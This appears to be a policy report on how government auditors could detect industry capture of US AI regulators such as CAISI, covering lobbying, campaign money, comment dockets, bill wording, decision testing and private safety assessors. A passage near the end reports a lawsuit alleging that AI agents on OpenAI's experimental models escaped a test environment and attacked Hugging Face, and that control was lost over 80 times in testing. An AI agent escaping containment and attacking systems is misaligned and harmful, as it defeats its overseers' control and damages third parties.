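| Lobbying | Spending by regulated firms on lobbying that names the regulator ÷ spending by all groups that name it | Quarterly federal lobbying reports | Earlier quarters; groups on the other side | All the money went toward AI safety rules |
| Campaign money | AI groups' spending on members of the committees that oversee the regulator ÷ all outside spending on them | Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings | Other industries; opposing AI groups | The industry has a single aim |
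| Fee dependence | Income from regulated firms ÷ total income, plus the largest payer's share | Budgets and accounts | Other regulators that charge fees | Firms control what they pay for |
| Resource dependence | Tests that needed a developer's staff, computers or permission ÷ all tests | Test logs, access agreements | The UK institute; tests of freely downloadable models | A regulator that runs many tests is independent |

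AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each set a new high in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Such totals are imprecise because federal lobbying reports give one sum for the quarter and list the topics and agencies without dividing the money among them. Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which supplied much of the 2025 money, also lobby on taxes and antitrust, so anyone compiling an AI total has to decide how much of each report to include.

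The disclosure law covers approaches to Congress and to senior or political officials in the executive branch, but not comments filed in a public docket and generally not calls to career engineers. A developer could talk to CAISI's testers every day without reporting any of it as lobbying. An auditor should therefore use lobbying reports mainly to measure pressure on Congress and on the political officials above the regulator.

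Campaign spending is further removed from the regulator, since it reaches the legislators who write the regulator's mandate and set its budget. Leading the Future, a group of political committees opposed to strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which favors stronger safeguards. The two groups wanted different laws, and combining their totals as "AI industry money" would hide that difference. To measure spending rather than pledges, an auditor should use the committees' post-election reports to the FEC, which were due on December 3 and run through November 23. Even these filings will be incomplete, because nonprofit groups can keep many of their donors secret.

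A regulator's budget can show more direct dependence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer put CAISI's budget at about $15 million this year and the British institute's at almost six times as much. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. They differ because Transformer included half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, to be spent over two years. An auditor comparing regulators has to decide whether to count such money before calculating a ratio.

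More money could come from the developers. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI and allowed it to charge fees to large developers and verification organizations. CAISI could have spent the fees without waiting for Congress. If fees had covered all its costs, its fee dependence would have been 100%, and a handful of companies would have paid most of the fees. That needn't lead to capture, because the draft would have set the fees by public rulemaking and capped them at CAISI's costs, and a company couldn't have withheld payment over a test result it disliked.

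A developer can do that with voluntary access. NIST announced in 2024 that Kelly's agreements covered major new models before and after release. Without such an agreement, the government can test a closed model only in the form that the company sells to everyone. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so CAISI needed no permission from the Chinese company Z.ai to assess its GLM-5.2. An auditor could record how long each developer took to grant access, which requests it refused and whether testers had to use its computers.

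The test results are harder to use as a measure of independence. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer because it has less than a third as many staff. It may also have found some that the companies didn't list, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its own assessments. The test logs would show what CAISI found.

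### Meetings and public comments

| Indicator | Formula | Data source | Compare with | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting share | Hours spent with regulated firms ÷ hours spent with all outsiders, for each decision | Calendars, visitor logs, emails | Similar decisions; the weeks before and after a draft changed | Frequent meetings show capture |
| Comment share | Comments from regulated firms and their trade associations ÷ all substantive comments | Public dockets | Each group's success in getting changes | The group that wrote most won |
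| Text overlap | A company's distinctive proposals that the rule adopts ÷ all its distinctive proposals | Dated drafts and submissions | Proposals from rivals and critics | Similar text was copied |

CAISI would score high on meetings with industry whether or not it was captured. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research. An auditor would learn more from what changes around particular meetings. If staff drafted a warning about a model, met only the developer and then deleted the warning, that sequence would be worth investigating even if the meeting was the only one that month.

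The log also has to cover the office where decisions are made. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI apparently tested the technology days before the models went offline, but Transformer reports that its evaluations had little influence. The outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. Their conversations would not have appeared on CAISI's calendar. The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported in November that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, an arrangement that would make this problem worse.

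No federal law requires agencies to publish all their meetings with companies, but the White House office that reviews major regulations publishes a list of its meetings with outsiders about rules under review. If an AI regulator issued formal rules, an auditor could compare this list with the regulator's calendar to see who went to the White House office as well as, or instead of, the regulator.

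Public comments leave a fuller record. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the evidence commenters gave agencies on AI to find out whether companies use comments for "information capture". This happens when well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical material.

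The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. After they removed mass mailings, unusable files and comments shorter than two pages, 2,664 remained. They used an AI model to extract the citations from each comment and checked the results against a hand-labeled sample. They then compared six types of commenter, controlling for comment length and for repeated comments from the same organization.

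Businesses cited less than most other commenters. Comments from governments, universities, trade associations and civil society groups contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses mostly cited websites, while their trade associations cited far more laws and government documents. An auditor who left out the associations would therefore underestimate the industry's contribution.

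Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own work. More than half of the 779 organizations did so at least once, but 38 of them produced 55% of the self-citations. Only ten of those 38 were businesses, and 13 were civil society groups. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

That conclusion is limited in three ways. A company that owns the data can fill 40 pages with technical claims without citing anything. The websites that businesses cited could range from blog posts to detailed technical reports. Most importantly, the researchers measured what commenters supplied and could not test whether it changed a rule, because many of the proposals have not led to one.

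Their figures also show how easily a comment share can mislead. Businesses were the largest group in the final sample, with 709 comments, or 27%, but those 709 were only 5% of all the comments collected, most of which were short notes from individuals. An auditor who reported just one of these percentages could make the industry look dominant or negligible.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared what each group asked for with how the rule changed between the proposal and the final version. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that businesses wanted, but did not appear to do so for other groups.

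The two studies are compatible, because businesses can cite less evidence and still win more changes. The older finding comes from ordinary rules written long before AI was a political issue, and it doesn't show that the changes were bad, since business commenters may have pointed out real defects. Tran and colleagues' literature review also includes earlier studies that found little business advantage. Another study in the review covered 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to show a court that they considered it, so an auditor should count changes to the text rather than mentions of comments.

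### OpenAI's blueprint beside the Great American AI Act

Of these indicators, similar wording between a company's proposal and a bill is the easiest to mistake for proof. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for federal AI law. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft two days later. The table compares ten of OpenAI's proposals with the draft and with SB 53, which California passed in 2025.

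| Proposal | OpenAI's blueprint | Great American AI Act draft | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and model reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits of large developers | Every year | Every six months | No |
| Federal approval of private assessors | Yes | Yes | No |
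| A legal basis and more money for CAISI | Permanent | For three years | No |
| Easier hiring of technical experts for CAISI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Federal override of state laws | Yes | For three years | No |
| Compulsory CAISI test before release | Yes | No | No |
| Monitoring of AI that speeds up AI development | Yes | No | No |

The draft contains eight of the ten proposals. But three of the eight are also in SB 53, and OpenAI openly based its plan on the California, New York and Illinois laws. It calls this "reverse federalism", in which the states develop a common approach and Congress then adopts it. Lehane (2026) made the same case for OpenAI in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Two texts that borrow from the same law will resemble each other even without any contact between their writers.

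The draft's details also point to California. It defines a frontier model by 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and a large developer by $500 million in revenue. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. All these figures are in SB 53, and none is in OpenAI's blueprint.

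Without the three proposals from SB 53, the overlap is a fairer five out of seven, or 71%, but some of the five have other possible sources. An auditor would have to check the New York and Illinois laws for audit requirements. *Both eyes open* discussed markets for private regulators in 2023, and the White House had pressed for limits on state AI laws since 2025. The percentage also depends on how the auditor divides the proposals. For instance, all three texts cover the security of model weights, and listing that separately would raise the original overlap to nine out of 11.

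The dates make direct copying from the published blueprint very unlikely. The pages of the draft are stamped 9:26 a.m. on June 2. OpenAI's document is dated the same day, and the company's post announcing it, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), is dated June 3. But the two sides could have exchanged ideas privately before then. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders that same week.

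Some of the differences go against the company. The draft would have made developers pay fees and undergo audits twice as often as OpenAI proposed, but it left out OpenAI's compulsory test before release. Khan points out that this test was weaker than it sounds, because CAISI couldn't have blocked a model and a developer could have released it if CAISI missed the deadline. She also criticizes OpenAI's plan for having CAISI develop some of its measurement methods with the companies being measured, which would make the regulator more dependent on them.

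Points on which companies disagree are more useful for tracing influence. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse a release. The draft gave CAISI no such power, which puts it closer to OpenAI's position. But California's SB 53 doesn't include a power to block releases either, so even this similarity could have come from the California law.

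GAO audits agencies and wouldn't investigate how members of Congress wrote a bill, but it could use the same comparison on a regulator's rule. The strongest sign of influence would be distinctive wording that appears in no earlier law, that one company sent to the regulator, and that the regulator added to its next draft without recording a reason. Tracing a passage to a state law wouldn't entirely rule out industry influence, because the industry may have shaped that law too.

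## Testing whether decisions favour industry

Job moves, lobbying and borrowed wording give an auditor leads, but a regulator can show all three and still decide its cases correctly, so evidence of capture has to come from the decisions. GAO's bank audits mostly tested safeguards, and an auditor who wants to judge decisions needs a standard of proof from another source.

### What someone who alleges capture has to prove

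Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, "consistently or repeatedly" directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. One bad decision is therefore not enough. They expect anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that is "defeasible", meaning specific enough for someone to show that it is wrong.
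2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted, with intent, in a way that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the move.

In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested a practical definition of the public interest as what Congress passed, the President signed and, if anyone sued, the courts upheld. This suits GAO, which already uses statutes as audit criteria, and it saves auditors from deciding how much safety is worth. But it works only where the statute is specific, and auditors can't use it to detect capture of the legislature, because a regulator that faithfully followed a weak law would pass the test even if developers had persuaded Congress to write it.

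Showing that a company's efforts changed policy is harder, because the auditor needs to know what the regulator would have done without them. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, the law professor Cary Coglianese points out that influence, unlike lobbying, can't be observed. Auditors can instead compare the decision with an earlier draft, the staff's recommendation, or a similar case in which the company didn't lobby. Coglianese adds that influence may do no harm if it only offsets a regulator's tendency to impose costs far greater than the benefits.

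People who allege capture often point only to who gained, without showing what the industry did. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will almost certainly find some. A company's hopes are not proof either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. The letter contains only a prediction by an interested party, yet scholars have repeatedly cited it as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. An email in which an AI developer's lobbyist calls the regulator "friendly" would be weak evidence for the same reason.

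Complaints from the losing side are also weak evidence of capture. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, studied 41 Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents and found that groups that didn't get their way were more likely to call the process captured than groups that did.

Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, capture depends on the company's intent, so officials can be captured without knowing it. Proof of that intent would usually have to come from the company's own papers, which GAO mostly can't demand. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting it. The board decided which airlines could enter the US market until deregulation, but even in that case they find proof of industry action and intent hard to find.

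An audit office can report that a regulator repeatedly departed from its statute in the largest developers' favor, and set out what those developers had asked for, without proving that they caused the departures. It should also report how far each decision was from what the statute required, because capture comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if it isn't.

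### Six kinds of decision to check

CAISI's voluntary testing involves few legal duties, so the rules in this table come from the July text of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Decision | What to count | Rule in the July text | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softening a finding | Serious concerns in the first draft that are milder or missing in the final version | None specific to the regulator's drafts | New test results answered the concern |
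| Extending a deadline | Extensions granted ÷ extensions requested, for each developer | Very large developers must respond to an IVO's assessment within 30 days | The regulator asked for more data late |
| Waiving a penalty | Confirmed violations with no penalty ÷ all confirmed violations | Up to $1 million per violation per day, if the attorney general sues | The developer reported the fault itself and fixed it |
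| Accepting a redaction | Overbroad redactions left in place, whether or not anyone disputed them | In IVO assessments, only what is "reasonably necessary" to protect interests such as trade secrets and security | The passage would have helped an attacker |
| Raising a threshold | Developers and models that the change releases | Thresholds must cover those that present catastrophic risk | Computing became cheaper |
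| Overruling staff | Rejected recommendations, divided into stricter and more lenient results | The Commerce Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before suspending a model | The staff had made a mistake |

Auditors should count both the findings that managers made milder and those they made harsher. Suppose managers altered 40 staff findings in a year. If they made 21 milder and 19 harsher, that looks like ordinary editing. If they made 36 milder, auditors should check whether those 36 involve the same developer or manager.

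A regulator can do some of these favours without making a formal decision. Under the July text, large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer proposes and the Under Secretary accepts. A captured office could accept annual summaries, which would let developers report less often without missing a deadline. Redactions pose a similar problem. The Under Secretary would have to rule on a redaction in an IVO's assessment only if a federal or participating state official objected to it. The share of disputes that developers win would mean little if nobody objected to the worst redactions, so auditors should compare the redacted and full versions themselves.

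The regulator's files would not be enough to test decisions about penalties. The US attorney general would bring the federal cases, and an IVO could refer violations directly to the attorney general, so the Justice Department's files might be the only ones that show who let a case drop.

The Commerce Secretary would have to explain in writing any finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. But a captured Secretary would be more likely to make no finding, so an auditor should start with the IVO warnings that did not lead to an order.

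To judge whether the suspect decisions were wrong, an audit office could give two outside specialists the evidence that the regulator had, without the developer's name or the outcome, and ask each what they would have decided. If both kept choosing stricter outcomes than the regulator had, the regulator would have trouble defending its leniency as a matter of judgment. However, the specialists might still recognize the model, and if a private auditor had falsified a report, it would mislead them as it had misled the regulator.

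### Thresholds that can only go up

A change to a threshold can affect more models than dozens of individual decisions. Under the July text, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and AI spending, but not lower them.

There is a reasonable case for this restriction. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit will catch more small firms whose models pose little danger, and inflation has the same effect on the limits for revenue and spending. Companies could also be confident that an agency won't suddenly bring them under the law, since only Congress could do that. The restriction also protects against one form of capture, because a large developer couldn't get the Under Secretary to impose costly duties on smaller rivals by lowering a threshold.

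The main argument against it is that computing power is an unreliable measure of danger. Better algorithms produce the same abilities with less computing, so a future model below the limit could be as dangerous as one above it today. The bill's criteria require the Under Secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" and to set the limits so that they cover whatever presents catastrophic risk. But the Under Secretary could not lower a limit even if the evidence supported doing so. A mistaken increase might also be permanent, because the bill gives no express power to reverse one.

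The case against a one-way power seems stronger, because such a power leaves the regulator unable to correct an error that benefits developers. Congress could instead protect small firms by requiring long notice before any reduction.

To test an increase, an auditor could list every developer and model it would exempt and check whether any had reported a critical safety incident or done badly in a safety assessment. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, so GAO could do this check before any developer's duties ended.

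### Other reasons a regulator may seem lenient

| Explanation | Pattern in the decisions | Records that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Errors favor the firms that pressed for them | A company's request, then a change with no recorded reason |
| Too little money or skill | Delays and errors affect every developer, and some errors are too strict | Vacancies, backlogs and rejected budget requests |
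| Political direction | Many cases change at once, often after an election or an order | Written instructions from above |
| Honest disagreement | Similar evidence leads to similar results, whoever the developer is | Reasons and dissents written at the time |
| Government coercion | Companies give up things they wanted to keep | Threats, demands and the dates of the concessions |

The second explanation could easily apply to CAISI. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that it has a $15 million operating budget, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says it needs $84 million a year to carry out President Trump's AI action plan. An office with 18% of the money it needs will skip tests and miss deadlines even if every employee is honest. The auditor should check whether this happened for all developers. If CAISI skipped tests mainly for the largest ones,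 that could be favoritism, but their models may also take the most work to test.

The $84 million is only one think tank's estimate. If developers had lobbied to keep the budget this small, the capture would be in Congress or the White House, and an auditor wouldn't find it in the case files of CAISI's testers.

Procedural requirements can slow a regulator as much as a lack of funding can. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Old and New Capture* argues that agencies can be ineffective even when their staff are committed to the public interest. It notes that Congress, presidents and the courts have imposed dozens of new procedural requirements on agencies over 30 years.

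In 2025 the government also directed CAISI toward standards and innovation, with evaluations concentrated on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026). If CAISI neglected other dangers after that, its staff may have been following instructions. Elected leaders can lawfully set such priorities, and Carpenter and Moss think deregulation that voters have approved is less likely to be capture than deregulation that an agency starts itself. But a company can also lobby those leaders to instruct the regulator, so the auditor should find out who asked for the instruction.

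Capture is difficult to distinguish from honest disagreement because a regulator can agree with a company for good reasons. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, warns that the public's and the industry's interests sometimes coincide, and that a regulator may rationally treat firms differently because the firms differ. For example, a developer with a good safety record might deserve a shorter review. The auditor can check whether a smaller company with an equally good record also got a shorter review.

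From the outside, government coercion can look like capture, because in both cases the company and the officials end up agreeing. The Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic in a recent dispute, though as a customer rather than a safety regulator. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, a month after a court in California ruled that a parallel one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

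The June export controls on Anthropic's Fable model also put pressure on the company. They barred only foreign nationals, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from public use. Axios concluded that AI companies now need to keep the government happy, even though the administration calls its review of new models voluntary.

A developer in that position might praise its regulator and agree to whatever it asks, and an auditor who saw only the friendly relationship could mistake it for capture. The auditor should instead ask whether the regulator dropped a safety concern to suit the company, which suggests capture, or the company dropped an objection to suit the government, which suggests coercion. Both can happen in the same deal if officials overlook a fault in return for a political concession. Harsh treatment of one company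 also helps its competitors, so the auditor should check whether any of them pressed for it.

### Combining the indicators

Auditors can easily overrate a collection of weak indicators. They can check their judgment with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The auditor converts the initial probability of capture into odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each indicator. The ratio is the chance of seeing the indicator if the regulator is captured, divided by the chance of seeing it if the regulator isn't.

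Consider a hypothetical regulator with a 20% initial probability of capture, which is odds of 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8). The auditor finds three indicators, and all the figures are invented:

| Indicator | Chance if captured | Chance if not captured | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers softened findings, mostly for the largest developers | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Managers often overruled staff who wanted stricter action | 50% | 25% | 2 |
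| The office accepted overbroad redactions | 45% | 30% | 1.5 |

If the indicators are independent, the new odds are 0.25 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.25. That is a probability of 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or about 69%.

But managers often soften a finding by overruling the person who wrote it. If the overruled advice and the softened findings record the same incidents, the advice adds no new evidence and the auditor should leave it out. The odds are then 0.25 × 3 × 1.5 = 1.125, and the probability falls to about 53%.

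A rival explanation can lower the probability of capture just as much. An underfunded regulator might soften findings because it lacks the evidence to defend them. If this raised the chance of softened findings without capture from 20% to 40%, the likelihood ratio for softened findings would fall from 3 to 1.5. Even if all three indicators were counted as independent, the probability of capture would again be about 53%.

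The calculation should also include evidence in the regulator's favor. Suppose the regulator had also imposed the expected penalties, and that 50% of captured regulators do so, compared with 80% of others. The ratio would be 0.625 (50/80), and the probability of capture would fall from 69% to 58%.

The initial probability matters even more. With the same three independent indicators, an auditor who started at 5% would end at 32%, and one who started at 50% would end at 90%. Nobody has measured any of these numbers for AI regulators, and Carpenter complained in ProMarket that there are no agreed warning signs for capture in general. Reporting a 69% chance of capture would imply far too much precision. The arithmetic is still useful within the audit team, because it helps auditors spot double counting and requires them to estimate how often an honest regulator would produce the same evidence.

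### How many files to read

Suppose a regulator improperly softened 10% of its files. An auditor who checks 29 files at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one softened file, because the chance that all 29 are clean is 0.9<sup>29</sup>, or about 5%. The auditor would need 59 files for the same chance if the regulator had softened only 5% of its files, or if it had softened 10% but half of those looked normal. A clean sample of 29 suggests that the rate is below 10%, but does not show that it is zero.

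These figures assume a large pool of files, which an AI regulator may not have. If six developers each released four models a year, there would be only 24 files, fewer than the sample requires. The auditor should then read them all, which also removes the risk of missing the most important decision. A random sample is no more likely to include that decision than a trivial one.

Even when the auditor reads every file, chance can still distort small counts. Say the regulator softened eight of the 24 files, including three of one developer's four. If softening were unrelated to the developer, a developer named in advance would have three or more softened files about 9% of the time. But the auditor picked out this developer after seeing the results, and the chance that at least one of the six developers would have three or more is about 50%. The count is therefore weak evidence. A message in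 one of those files showing that the developer asked for the exact change the manager then made would be much stronger.

### Enforcement records under the state laws

Only California's law, SB 53, has been in force long enough to have an enforcement record, and no lawsuit or penalty under it appears to be public. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Bullock wrote in July that the audit requirements in Illinois were not yet in effect.

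The closest example is a suit that California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI hosting platform, for about two and a half days. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of the escape, and says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices in question, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues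 OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, the state's new AI law. One possible reason is that SB 53 is narrow. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. But SB 53 also requires large developers to implement their published safety plans, and the complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, so a claim under SB 53 may have been possible. The unfair competition law covers business practices that violate other statutes, so SB 53 could still come into the case. An auditor could learn from the attorney general's internal memos why the office chose the laws it did.

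The lack of SB 53 penalties doesn't show leniency either. Bullock reports that xAI complies with the law by publishing a bare-bones plan that describes its safety practices in general terms. A regulator can't waive a penalty if the company hasn't broken the rule. The regulator may also lack the facts to prove a violation. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI in September and says the company still hasn't answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

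Suing one of the largest developers is some evidence that the industry hasn't captured the attorney general's office, but not strong evidence, because even a friendly prosecutor would find it hard to ignore such a public attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that had demanded answers from the company.

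The state auditor would learn more from less public decisions. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If his office closes the Anthropic inquiry without action, the auditor could compare its reasons with those in the OpenAI file. The auditor could also check how the Office of Emergency Services followed up each incident report it received. That office must publish yearly summaries starting in 2027, but they will be anonymized, so the auditor would need the original reports to see whether the office treats some developers more gently than others.

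## Checking the independence of private safety auditors

A regulator that relies on private auditors can end up serving developers even if nobody influences its own staff. If developers capture the auditors, the regulator will receive reassuring reports and may honestly base its decisions on bad information. McAllister's *Regulation by Third-Party Verification* describes third-party verification as a partial privatization of regulation, in which companies must hire independent third parties to verify their data and judge whether they comply. Governments use it because agencies lack the resources to monitor companies themselves, but those agencies will also struggle to monitor the verifiers.

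The FRONTIER Act would rely on IVOs to assess the largest developers, so an audit of the regulator would have to cover the IVOs too. Most of the same tests would work for the auditors that companies have agreed to hire under the White House accord.

### From license to revocation

Under the July text, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a would-be IVO would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, its procedure for getting faults fixed, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding that the plan was adequate and that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The bill doesn't define independence and leaves the conflict-of-interest rules to regulations, which must at least make IVOs report their funding sources and audit their own personnel and leadership. The Under Secretary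 would decide how much of an IVO's income could come from one developer, whether its staff could own AI shares, and whether it could sell consulting to a company it assesses.

Each very large developer would then "retain", and so choose, an IVO. The bill does not specify who pays, but a company that retains an assessor normally does. For the separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety plan, the July text prohibits either side from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits fees that depend on the result. The section on IVOs contains neither rule, although their work involves more judgment. Even if result-based fees were banned, a developer could still reward a favorable report by renewing the contract. The bill sets no minimum term for an engagement and no limit on dismissing an IVO.

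The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose security rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect confidential information. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. An auditor should read those descriptions closely, because an IVO that repeatedly approves safeguards it could not examine is either careless or afraid of losing the client.

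A senior official at the IVO would certify that each report was accurate and that the IVO had no conflicts of interest. The developer couldn't hold a report back, because the Under Secretary would receive it at the same time. But nothing in the bill stops an IVO from discussing a draft with the developer first, as examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency did with banks. After receiving the report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any faults, and the IVO would have seven days to give an opinion on the plan. The developer would send that opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report.

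A developer that failed to respond could face a fine, but the bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting the IVO's recommendations. The regulations could specify when corrective action is mandatory. Otherwise the government would have little leverage until the risk became imminent. The IVO would then have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the AI model. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the IVO approach and supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools for closing gaps before a risk becomes imminent.

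The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license if the IVO lost its independence, strayed seriously from its plan or used obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This gives an IVO a reason to look for dangers, but also to list every conceivable weakness to protect its license. A long list of recommendations is therefore not evidence of a tough assessment, and auditors should check whether the IVO made clear which faults mattered most.

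### What legal immunity does to incentives

A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed the law and the Under Secretary's rules could not, by definition, have committed willful misconduct. An IVO would therefore owe victims nothing for harm caused by carelessness. It would also be immune from claims for property damage, such as the destruction of a power grid, even if it had been dishonest.

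A decent argument for immunity is that a catastrophe could cost many times what an assessment firm is worth, and few firms would enter the market if one mistake could ruin them. Those that did might refuse to approve anything. But without lawsuits, the main threat to an IVO would be losing its license, and a captured Under Secretary could decline to revoke it. The bill's fines apply to developers, not IVOs, although the attorney general could seek a court order against an IVO, and general laws against lying to the government would still apply.

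Ordinary liability might not deter a lenient IVO much either. Suppose an IVO has $50 million in assets and earns $2 million a year in profit from one developer. If leniency added a 1% yearly chance of a disaster for which a court would hold the IVO liable, its expected loss would be at most $500,000 a year, because it can't pay out more than it has, so keeping the client would still be profitable. Congress could strengthen the incentive by capping liability at a level that insurers would cover and requiring IVOs to buy the insurance. Insurers would then have a financial reason to check the IVOs' work.

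### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and reported pollution readings to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

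These safeguards didn't work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. The low price suggested that many auditors weren't taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy, paying the least accurate quarter 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

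Late in the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. A suspicious 73% of the auditors' particle readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

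The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining. But some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

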